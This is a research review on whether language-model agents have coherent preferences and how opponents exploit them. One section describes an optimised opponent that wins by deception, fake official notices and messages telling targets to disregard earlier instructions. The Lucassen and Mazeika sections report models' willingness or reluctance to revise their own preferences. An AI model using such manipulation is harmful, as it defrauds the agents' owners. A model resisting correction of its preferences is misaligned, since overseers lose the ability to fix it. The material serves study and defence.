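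*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* tested ten Llama models on 60,000 choices between simple gambles. For each set of answers, the researchers compared an explanation that permits only transitive patterns with one that permits any pattern. They counted a violation only if the second made the answers more than three times as likely. In 600 such comparisons they found 11 violations, seven of them in one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Ten of the 11 broke the rule that a mixture of consistent rankings must obey, and only one showed a cycle in a model's majority choices. Avoiding cycles this often is impressive for small models, since only 12% of all possible patterns of choice among five options avoid them.

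### Cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers presented the pairs in both orders, usually sampled ten answers to each question, and fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies around a fixed average:

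P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average utility is one unit higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives the model an 84% chance of choosing x. The better the formula fits, the closer the model's choices are to a single ranking with noise.

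A utility function fitted the models' choices better as the models became more capable, measured by scores on a general-knowledge exam. The probability that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell steeply, to below 1% in the largest models. Stronger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average of its prizes' utilities. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the strongest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

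Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models have more complete preferences, but they measure this by how confidently a model chooses. A model that always made the same arbitrary choices would score well on that measure. They acknowledge that greater decisiveness alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent. The low rate of cycles is better evidence, though it comes from comparing very different outcomes. A model can easily avoid contradicting itself about a parrot, a terminally ill child and $3,000, because one option is clearly preferable in most of the comparisons.

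### Improving an outcome in seven steps

Ajayi and colleagues object that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of choices proves little, because people who trust an agent need its preferences to extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better variations of each, every one differing from the original in one respect. Each outcome and its variations formed a ladder from worst to best. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each step up was a real improvement, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

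Each model they tested compared all seven versions of an outcome with 30 fixed statements about other matters. It faced every pair 20 times, ten in each order. This produced a curve of seven win rates for each combination of ladder and statement, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes the monotonicity test if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The table gives the results for the six models tested both with and without reasoning before the answer. The last two columns show how many curves had a statistically reliable trend.

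| Model | Curves that never fall, no reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a reliable trend, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

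Across all 16 configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, but improving an outcome sometimes made them less likely to choose it over something else.

The test is strict because one different answer out of 20 is enough to fail a curve, and each curve has six steps at which it can fall. If the risk of a fall were the same at every step and independent of the other steps, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a fall at about 8% of steps. The figure would be about 20% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning and about 4% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The lowest score, 10.1% for a GLM-4.5 model trained only on text prediction, isn't comparable with the rest because the researchers calculated its win rates from the probabilities it assigned to each answer. Win rates calculated this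 way can dip by amounts too small to show up in a count of 20 answers.

Some of the falls in win rate may come from near-ties. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. A near-tie then tends to come out the same way in every trial, so a slight effect of wording could move a win rate from 1 to 0 between neighbouring versions. Ajayi and colleagues concede that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring versions apart, but then the models should also have struggled to rank those versions directly, and they rarely did.

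High scores are harder to interpret because a flat curve also passes. If the win rate stays at 0 or 1, the model has a clear preference that the improvements are too small to change. If it stays near 50%, the model may have a preference gap, meaning that it ranks the versions against each other but not against the statement. But a model that always answered "A" would also produce a flat curve at 50%, and would pass every test without having any preferences. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its curves were notably flat.

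Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models and lowered it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid, but the share of curves with a reliable trend fell in all six. Part of the gain may therefore come from curves that became flatter rather than better ordered. Flatter curves could still be an improvement if reasoning made the models more decisive and moved their win rates to 0 or 1, but the pass rate alone can't show whether that happened.

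Model size had no consistent effect on scores. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full model without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, passed 60.0% of its curves without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 passed with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more consistent than the larger one. They did not test this, and six of their 16 configurations come from the GPT-5.4 family.

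These results don't refute the finding that cycles become rare in larger models. A model can avoid cycles among very different outcomes and still handle small improvements badly, because more of the comparisons are then close to a tie. Mazeika and colleagues also compared very weak models with strong ones, while Ajayi and colleagues mostly compared recent models that were all fairly strong. Coherence may improve quickly at first and then stop rising with ability. If so, progress alone may not remove the remaining inconsistency.

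Consistency also varied by subject. Among models that reasoned, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but a few oddly worded outcomes could account for the difference, because religion had only one ladder, personal freedom three, and life and species four.

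### Reasoning and the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms of expected utility:

- *Completeness*: they asked each question in both orders, and counted a violation if the model refused to compare the options or changed its choice with the order.
- *Transitivity*: they asked for all three comparisons within a triple, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent so that someone dies, and telling the truth so that someone dies.
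- *Continuity*: they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent model switches to the gamble once and never switches back.
- *Independence*: they checked whether a model that preferred $30 to $20 still did so when each prize came with the same 33% chance of getting $10 instead.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on non-reasoning models in economic settings, because they often fail even basic requirements.

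Some of these tests measure skill more than preference. In the questions about continuity and independence, the researchers told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model that followed this instruction and calculated correctly would pass, whatever its own preferences, and reasoning helps with calculation. The results are good evidence that reasoning models can pursue a stated goal consistently, but weaker evidence that they have consistent goals of their own.

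The completeness test also counts it as a violation when a model's answer changes with the order of the options, whereas Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference. The permitted answers were "A", "B" and "Indifferent", so a model with a preference gap could not report it accurately.

A model's answer may not reflect the reasoning before it. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B had to say whether it preferred $20 or $30. It reasoned at length that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered "B", the option for $30.

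Instructions could also change a model's preferences without making it much less coherent. With no special instructions, Qwen3-4B gambled when the gamble had the higher expected payoff and otherwise took the sure sum. When Tak and colleagues told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled. When they told it to act angry, it gambled more, even where it could expect to lose. Its score on the axioms fell only modestly in either case. An agent can thus make opposite choices under two instructions while being fairly coherent under each, so pooling the two sets of answers may produce cycles that neither set contains.

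### Noise, several rankings or none

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain models' inconsistent answers. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which US city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit. If answers come from fixed scores plus noise, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The researchers measured how far the answers fell short of this rule, then simulated how large the shortfall would be if the answers came from one set of scores with any form of independent noise.

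The real shortfalls were too large in nearly every combination of model and task. This held when the researchers looked at one wording and one order of options at a time, so changes in wording or order can't explain it.

A shortfall can occur without a cycle, however. If a model chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, it would break the rule even though its majority choices followed the ranking A, B, C. The test therefore rules out a simple kind of noise, but it doesn't show how often a broker could get a model to trade in a circle.

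Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several rankings, much as in Goldstein's example. Within any one ranking, the chance of choosing item *i* over item *j* is

p = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

where θ is an item's score in that ranking and α is the chance that the model picks at random. For each model they estimate an effective number of rankings, which is 2 if two rankings are equally common and close to 1 if one dominates. Two of the model families include an older and a newer version.

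| Task | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B (newer) | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3.6 35B (newer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to hit | 1.93 | 1.00 | 2.81 | 2.85 |
| Half-lives | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.48 | 2.97 |
| Jokes | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.03 | 1.11 |

The newer Qwen model was more unified on facts and jokes but not on moral choices, while the newer Gemma model was more unified on moral choices and much less so on jokes. These results don't support a general claim that inconsistency fades in newer models. A single ranking also isn't always a sign of quality. Chawla and colleagues suspect that some models have one ranking on half-lives because they know too little to be confused in more than one way.

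The rankings for factual questions seem to reflect confusion rather than conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest American city, 41st in its most common ranking and third in two others that together accounted for 41% of its choices.

The mixture often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did. However, the analysis allowed at most five rankings, and in trials on artificial data it reliably recovered the true structure only up to four, so estimates near five are doubtful. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise affecting several items at once could look like a mixture. Their rule failed even for models that seemed to have one ranking, such as Gemma 4 31B on moral choices, so a mixture can't be the whole explanation.

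Wasson and colleagues found even less support for mixtures in a test of moral judgement run between January and April 2026. They used GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. The models had to say which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated a different principle, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. There were seven principles, and so 21 pairs, which the researchers repeated at six levels of severity and in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so the results had no sampling noise.

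A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of the 60 sets. In 36 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking, which would happen by coin toss in about one set in 400. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

Wasson and colleagues tested each model at each level of severity with the options in both orders. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed the model's ranking of the seven violations or the contradictions that prevented a ranking. At one level of severity, Grok judged physical harm the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

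Averaging each model's probabilities over the 12 sets concealed all this. On the averages, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 sets did.

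In the earlier studies, Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, and Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers from four wordings and both orders together. Averaging is reasonable for learning a model's general tendency, but the average can be a poor guide to the single answer a user or a broker gets when asking a question in one order. The moral test also has limits. The acts in each set differed somewhat in severity, and because all the models answered immediately, the test can't show how much of the instability would remain if they reasoned first.

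### Whether models would remove their own cycles

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected advanced agents to notice their inconsistencies and repair them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) tested whether two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, would want to repair theirs. The researchers asked each model which of two cards it would rather have in the card game Dominion. They did this for every pair of cards in 50 random sets of six, and searched the answers for cycles. They then described a cycle to the model that produced it and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle. They used six versions of this question, some of which asked about keeping the cycle instead.

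GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5 Turbo and, unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo, chose to remove them 100% of the time under all six versions. Lucassen and colleagues warned that if more capable models are more willing to give up preferences that don't survive reflection, they might also give up safe behaviour that depends on not thinking about it too hard.

The experiment measured only the models' answers, since neither model could change itself. Dominion also has a clear aim, so a cycle in preferences among its cards is plainly a mistake. An agent might find it harder to give up a preference about something it valued for its own sake. Mazeika and colleagues found evidence of such reluctance when they described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and compared the model's utility for each future with the strength of the original preference. Larger models were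 less inclined to accept large reversals. Removing a cycle means reversing at least one preference, so a model might agree that its cycles should be removed but object to every way of doing so.

### Whether answers predict behaviour

All these tests consist mostly of questions with nothing at stake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared language models' answers to such questions with their behaviour in games. The models took 15 standard tests of how much an agent cares about its own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also played three games in which each player's interest conflicted with the group's, such as sharing a limited resource.

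The preferences estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played. But estimates of a model's preferences and of its tendencies to plan badly or repeat itself, both based on its play in one game, helped to predict its play in the other games. The models' behaviour therefore had some stable structure that direct questions did not reveal. A purchasing agent might likewise contradict itself in a survey about suppliers but trade consistently, or give perfectly transitive answers and still accept a series of bad offers.

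## What opponents can extract from language-model agents

A contradiction in a model's answers costs money only if someone trades on it. Some researchers calculate what a bettor could win from a model's stated forecasts. The calculated losses come purely from incoherence, but nobody has collected the winnings. Other researchers have models play games with prizes or prices and count what the models end up with. Losses in these games did occur, at least in the games' scoring, but incoherence is only one of several possible causes.

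### Losses on paper

*Dutch Books for Language Models* applies the penalty Andrews proposed for inconsistent beliefs. The researchers chose 100 pairs of a stock and a date, showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would be in a given range. The four basic ranges (a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise) combine into 14 events, such as "any rise" or "anything but a large fall". Each model answered each question in a separate session, as it would if the questions came from different users.

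A computer then looked for the most profitable set of bets at the model's own prices:

profit = max over bets *b* of [ min over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor buys bᵢ tickets that each pay $1 if event *i* happens, or sells them if bᵢ is negative. The inner part gives the bettor's result in the worst outcome, and the outer part maximizes that result over all allowed bets. Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor who found any contradiction could win an unlimited amount by placing larger bets. This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly.

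In one especially incoherent case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in the stock, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a $1 ticket on each of them for 26.1 cents in total and sell a third of a ticket on the combined event for 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps about 1.1 cents for each $1 of tickets, or 0.011 per unit staked. This number also measures how incoherent the forecasts are, because raising the first two by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 would make them agree, and no set of smaller changes would.

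Across 15 models, the average profit an opponent could guarantee ranged from 0.002 per unit staked against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. Even against GPT-OSS-120B, an opponent could guarantee a profit of at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days.

Irrelevant remarks could raise GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence roughly tenfold. The researchers added a short note from the person asking for the forecast, saying, for example, that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes made the forecasts less coherent. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%. The second effect makes sense if the model moves its answer towards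 a number it has just read. Suppose it would otherwise give an event 30% and its opposite 70%. If the guess pulls the first answer up to 34% and leaves the second unchanged, the two add up to 104%, and a bettor can lock in 2 cents per $1 of tickets.

Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all of the incoherence. A company that wants consistent forecasts could ask related questions together, which may be simpler than repairing the answers afterwards, the approach Chadwick and colleagues proposed. But the company has to know which questions are related, and an opponent who asks them one at a time will still get inconsistent answers.

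All these profits are calculated, since nobody placed the bets, and the researchers point out that the forecasts were not tradable. The money pump index, which *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) illustrates with a record of three purchases, also calculates what a broker could have taken. A real agent could protect itself with a margin. If it bought every ticket for one cent less than its forecast implied and sold every ticket for one cent more, the bettor's guaranteed profit would fall by one cent per $1 of tickets. On 94 of the 100 stock-days, that is more than the bettor's average profit against GPT-OSS-120B. Mistral Small 3.2 would need a margin of about 20 cents, which would also drive away most honest customers.

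Forecasts can also conflict over time. Suppose the steel buyer gives a shipment a 60% chance of arriving on time and expects a report from the mill tomorrow. If we average the forecasts it would make after each possible report, weighted by how likely it thinks each report is, we should get 60% again. If we get 50%, a broker can sell it tickets at today's price, buy them back at tomorrow's, and use side bets on the report to make the gain certain. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, derive the largest share of the agent's wealth that such a scheme can take:

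maximum sure loss = D / (1 + D)

D measures the distance between the current forecast and the average future forecast. For a yes-or-no event, D is the difference between the two probabilities. Here that difference is 0.1, so the buyer could lose about 9% of its money.

Such figures may not predict actual losses. The same work tested eight statistical models, none of them language models, on choosing which data to collect next. Two formulas that always agree for a coherent model led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. However, the loss from a changed decision depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were, and was not correlated with how incoherent the model was.

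### Bets against the model's own forecast

A Dutch book assumes that an agent will trade at the odds it states. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested that assumption with 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They obtained probabilities from seven models, both by asking for a number and by reading the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers. They then told the models the market's probability and asked them to bet part of a $100 budget.

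For some goals, there is a formula for the best bet. If a model wants to maximise the logarithm of its wealth, gives an event probability *q*, and can buy at a market price *m* below *q*, it should stake this fraction of its budget:

(q − m) / (1 − m)

A model that forecasts a 55.4% probability when the market price implies 45.4% should therefore bet about $18.30. With this goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet given their own forecasts than a bet of zero would have been.

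Some of that could be poor arithmetic, so Pal and colleagues also checked whether the models at least bet on the side their own forecasts favored. No model did so more than 79% of the time under any version of the test, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Such a bet has a negative expected return by the model's own forecast. For example, if a model forecasts a 60% chance of an event and the market price implies 45%, a ticket that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen costs 55 cents but is worth only 40 cents by the model's forecast. Whether the other side of the bet gains depends on whether the model's forecast was better than the market's.

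Pal and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation by having the models bet on a fair coin at skewed odds. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly, and every model except Gemma 2 9B consistently chose the correct side. But a model might still bet on whatever it thinks will happen, even when the market overprices it. Such a model would back an event it considers 70% likely at a market price of 80 cents, when it should bet against it. The coin test would not reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

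The models' beliefs may also have differed between the two measurements. When betting, the models were told to form their own estimate and were allowed to reason, whereas one of the two ways of measuring belief allowed only a single-letter answer. Seeing the market price could also have changed a model's estimate, though moving part of the way towards that price would shrink a bet without reversing it. Pal and colleagues accept that some of the inconsistency may come from how they measured confidence. The models bet fairly consistently under two different goals, which suggests that their bets followed a pattern that their stated forecasts didn't explain.

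By contrast, the later *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities models state are relatively good measures of the beliefs behind their actions, especially for highly capable models. It studied decisions that depend on a single unknown yes-or-no fact. The models that Pal and colleagues tested are now well over a year old, so the gap between forecasts and actions may have narrowed. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds that an agent can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. A Dutch book against an agent's actions therefore requires both contradictory forecasts and a willingness to act on them. An agent that bets against its forecasts may escape a particular Dutch book by accident but lose money in some other way.

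### Defaults and suggestions

A seller can influence a purchasing agent by how it presents options, even if it says nothing false. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared 14 models with people in a game where players choose a basket of prizes. The numbers of prizes in each basket start out hidden, and the player pays a small fee to reveal each one. A good player reveals just enough to choose well.

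In one version, the game offers a default basket that the player can accept or decline. People chose this basket 51% of the time when nothing marked it as the default and 88% of the time when it was the default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose it every time once it was the default. This didn't hurt them, because the default was the basket with the most prizes in total and was usually a good choice. With the default, nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points, about the same as people. But an agent that accepts every default would do badly if an opponent chose a poor basket as the default.

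Suggestions were a harder test because the game picked the suggested basket at random. If the suggestion came after the player had chosen a basket, people switched to it 25% of the time, while many models switched 42% to 77% of the time. Other models switched less often than people did. o3 Mini accepted only 7% of late suggestions, although it accepted early ones more often than people did. People's earnings barely changed when the game made suggestions, staying between 171 and 174 points, while most models earned between 137 and 166 with suggestions. Some of those models had played badly without suggestions too, but GPT-4o had matched people at 171 and fell behind once the game made suggestions.

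*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), an earlier version of the research, found that models sometimes swapped a basket they had already chosen for one worth less. Most of the numbers were still hidden, so the models may have lacked the information to identify the swap as a bad one, even though it resembles a single step of a money pump.

The strongest reasoning models did much better. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in how often they followed defaults, suggestions or highlighted information, and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed only on highlighting. But with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time, whereas with medium reasoning it did so less often than people. Reasoning costs money, so a company that economises on it for routine purchases may bring the weakness back.

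### An opponent that searches for profit

Nobody was trying to profit from the players in the basket game. Models can trade sensibly against ordinary opponents. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), models that traded an asset with one another kept its price close to its real value, while people in the same kind of market drove prices into bubbles. But this kind of market doesn't show what happens when one trader studies another to exploit it.

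Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built such an opponent in *Profit is the Red Team*. The opponent is a copy of GPT-5.2, and a search program improves its instructions. The program writes several variations, has the opponent use each one against a fixed target model, keeps those that earn the most, and writes new variations of them. Its only feedback is the opponent's profit, and it gets no description of what an attack looks like. Neither model's parameters change.

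The opponent and target play four games, in which they can exchange messages for up to ten turns:

- *Bargaining*: the players divide 100 points, and each pays a cost of 30 if they agree. If they don't agree, both get nothing.
- *Auction*: both players value an item at 30 and make one secret bid each. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.
- *Trade*: a buyer who values a service at 80 negotiates with a seller who would spend 40 to provide it.
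- *Shared project*: a project is worth 70 to each player and goes ahead if their secret contributions add up to at least 100. Otherwise they get their money back.

A player's surplus is what it gains after costs. In every game except the auction, the two players' combined surplus can't exceed 40, so an opponent that averages more than 40 must leave the target worse off than if it had walked away or contributed nothing. The table shows the opponent's average surplus over 20 games, before and after the search.

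| Game | Against GPT-OSS-120B | Against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 20.5 → 65.0 | 20.25 → 39.1 |
| Auction | 12.2 → 29.15 | 7.62 → 16.8 |
| Trade | 29.1 → 60.26 | 17.85 → 36.75 |
| Shared project | 14.5 → 70.0 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

Before the search, bargaining with either target ended close to an even split of the 40 available points. Afterwards, GPT-OSS-120B regularly accepted 5 points out of 100 in a deal that cost it 30, leaving it 25 points worse off than if it had refused. In the shared project, it paid for everything itself, spending at least 100 on something worth 70 to it. The trade result implies that it received about 20 for a service that cost it 40.

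GPT-5.2 lost an average of 13.1 points per game in the bargaining game, while its opponent gained 39.1. The two averages add up to 26, which is 65% of the 40 points shared in each deal, so the players must have reached a deal in 13 of the 20 games and failed to agree in the other seven. In the 13 deals, GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points on average. It was therefore better than GPT-OSS-120B at avoiding bad deals, but those it accepted were nearly as bad.

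The search kept whichever of the opponent's tactics were profitable, including extreme opening offers, false deadlines, invented rules, misleading explanations of the scoring, and messages that posed as official notices. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the opponent relied mainly on negotiating tactics rather than the usual tricks for breaking a model's safeguards. But their examples also include some of those tricks, such as messages telling the target to disregard its earlier instructions.

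Short written warnings helped the targets a great deal. Wang and colleagues took each target's worst games, asked it to summarise its mistakes as a few general rules, and put them at the start of its instructions.

| Target in the bargaining game | Average surplus without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
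| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 |

The targets' average surplus also became positive in the trade and shared-project games. In the auctions, the opponent no longer won the item for almost nothing. But even with the rules, no target came close to the 20 points it would have received from an even split of the bargaining surplus.

These results come from testing the rules against the same opponent that had exploited the targets before they had the rules. A real adversary would notice that its tactics had stopped working and look for new ones. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the rules usually still protect the targets when the opponent searches for new tactics, though some targets needed further rounds of attack and repair. The opponent also had an unusual advantage in the experiment because it could practise many times on an unchanging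 target. A supplier could do the same to a purchasing agent if it knew the agent's model and roughly what its instructions were.

### Which losses come from incoherence

A target that accepts −25 when it could have had 0 has followed a dominated strategy under the rules of the game, but its preferences may still be coherent. Suppose the opponent convinces the target that the display has swapped the two players' shares, so that an offer of 5 points is really an offer of 95. An agent with perfectly coherent preferences who believed this would accept and lose the same 25 points. There are at least four possible causes of the losses in these experiments.

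| Cause | What goes wrong | Could a coherent agent lose this way? | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | The agent's own preferences or forecasts conflict | No | It loses to an honest broker who tells it nothing new |
| Deception | The agent believes something false | Yes | The loss disappears when it can check the claim |
| Weak bargaining | The agent accepts a poor deal that is still better than none | Yes | It gains, but less than a better negotiator would |
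| Misplaced trust | The agent obeys the opponent instead of its owner | Yes | The loss disappears when it knows who sent the message |

Weak bargaining can't explain a negative surplus, because even a poor negotiator can refuse. It may explain part of the auction results, where a bidder who loses the item gets nothing. Deception and misplaced trust fit the worst bargaining losses better, given the tactics the search selected. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask the target just before it accepts how much it expects to gain. If it expects to gain 65 points, the opponent has deceived it. If it expects to lose 25 and accepts because it thinks an official has ordered it to, the cause is misplaced trust. If it expects to lose 25, recognises the opponent as an opponent, still wants to maximise its own surplus, and accepts anyway, incoherence is the most likely explanation left.

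The categories overlap because the targets had the true rules in their instructions. A target that believed a contradictory account of the scoring either held two beliefs that didn't fit together or gave too much weight to the word of someone who stood to gain. Beliefs may also get worse as a negotiation continues. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models could update their beliefs approximately as probability theory requires, but that this ability deteriorated over long interactions. Pal and colleagues found a similar decline in a test with only two steps. When they gave models further measurements from a patient's record, every model except GPT-4o predicted diabetes less accurately. Making an agent's preferences transitive would not correct faults like these, which concern how it learns from evidence.

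The success of the written rules doesn't show what caused the agents' earlier losses either. A rule against accepting any deal worse than walking away would protect an agent from a liar, but it could also stop some money pumps, including those that rely on cyclic preferences. An agent can follow such a rule whatever the cause of its losses.

Incoherence is easier to isolate in the basket game, where the cues contained no lies. A late suggestion is worth as much as an early one, so a model that accepts one and rejects the other is responding to the presentation. Yet even here, a model might take a suggestion as advice from someone who knows more than it does, which would be an error about evidence rather than incoherence. The losses were also smaller than in the bargaining game. GPT-4o's earnings fell by at least 5 points from 171 when the basket game made random suggestions, whereas a profit-seeking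 opponent in the bargaining game could turn a gain of about 20 points into a loss of 25. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that an agent's owner currently stands to lose more to an opponent who lies persuasively than to an honest one who knows the agent's inconsistencies.

### The missing money-pump test

No published experiment appears to have run a true money pump on language-model agents that remember their earlier trades. Lucassen and colleagues came closest. They studied preference cycles because these make simple money pumps possible, but they only asked models whether they wanted to remove their cycles and did not offer them a series of paid swaps. Other researchers' tests of transitivity also recorded models' answers without trading on them.

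Memory is the most important thing to vary. The online essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that Gustafsson assumes options already passed up are irrelevant to a choice. An agent that satisfies this assumption may remember its past trades but gives them no weight. A real agent with a record of paying twice for the same steel contract might weigh those trades heavily.

A suitable experiment would first look for cycles in a purchasing agent's preferences, before any trading. Researchers would ask the agent whether it would pay $1 to switch from supplier C to B, from B to A, and from A to C. The question would include the fee because a broker couldn't profit from a preference too weak to survive a $1 charge. The researchers would vary the wording and the order of the suppliers, and keep only the cycles in which the agent usually accepted each switch in every version.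 They would then give the agent a contract with C and an account containing $100. A simple program acting as the broker would offer the swaps one at a time in fixed, truthful wording, with no attempt at persuasion. The researchers would repeat these offers under different conditions.

| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Each offer comes in a new conversation, with no notes | How much a broker can take from an agent without memory |
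| All the offers come in one conversation | Whether seeing earlier trades stops the pump |
| New conversations, but the agent keeps its own notes | How well imperfect memory protects it |
| The agent sees the full list of offers in advance | Whether foresight protects it |
| The broker offers the swaps in the opposite direction | Whether the agent has cyclic preferences or just accepts offers |
| A separate program makes the agent follow one fixed ranking | How much of the loss remains without the cycle |

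The reversed offers are essential because they show whether an agent's preferences are really cyclic. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay to trade around the cycle in one direction and refuse every offer in the other. An agent that pays in both directions is either very agreeable or very changeable, and a broker could exploit it without finding any cycle. In the condition where the agent sees all the offers in advance, the researchers should also try the Upfront Money Pump, which targets agents that plan ahead.

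Such an experiment need not be large. The agent in Goldstein's example would complete the cycle in three offers about 22% of the time, compared with about 11% for a similar agent with a fixed ranking and ordinary noise. About 200 runs with each agent would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. They would then need longer runs to find out how many times an agent repeats the cycle before it notices, and whether it stops at $97 or at $1.

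If agents lose money only when each offer comes in a new conversation, their owners can solve most of the problem with a shared record of trades. If agents that can see their whole trading history still keep paying, the flaw is in how they choose, and better records won't be enough. Researchers could also test the profit-seeking opponent against the same agents and accounts, first with permission to lie and then restricted to true statements, to measure the costs of incoherence and deception in dollars.
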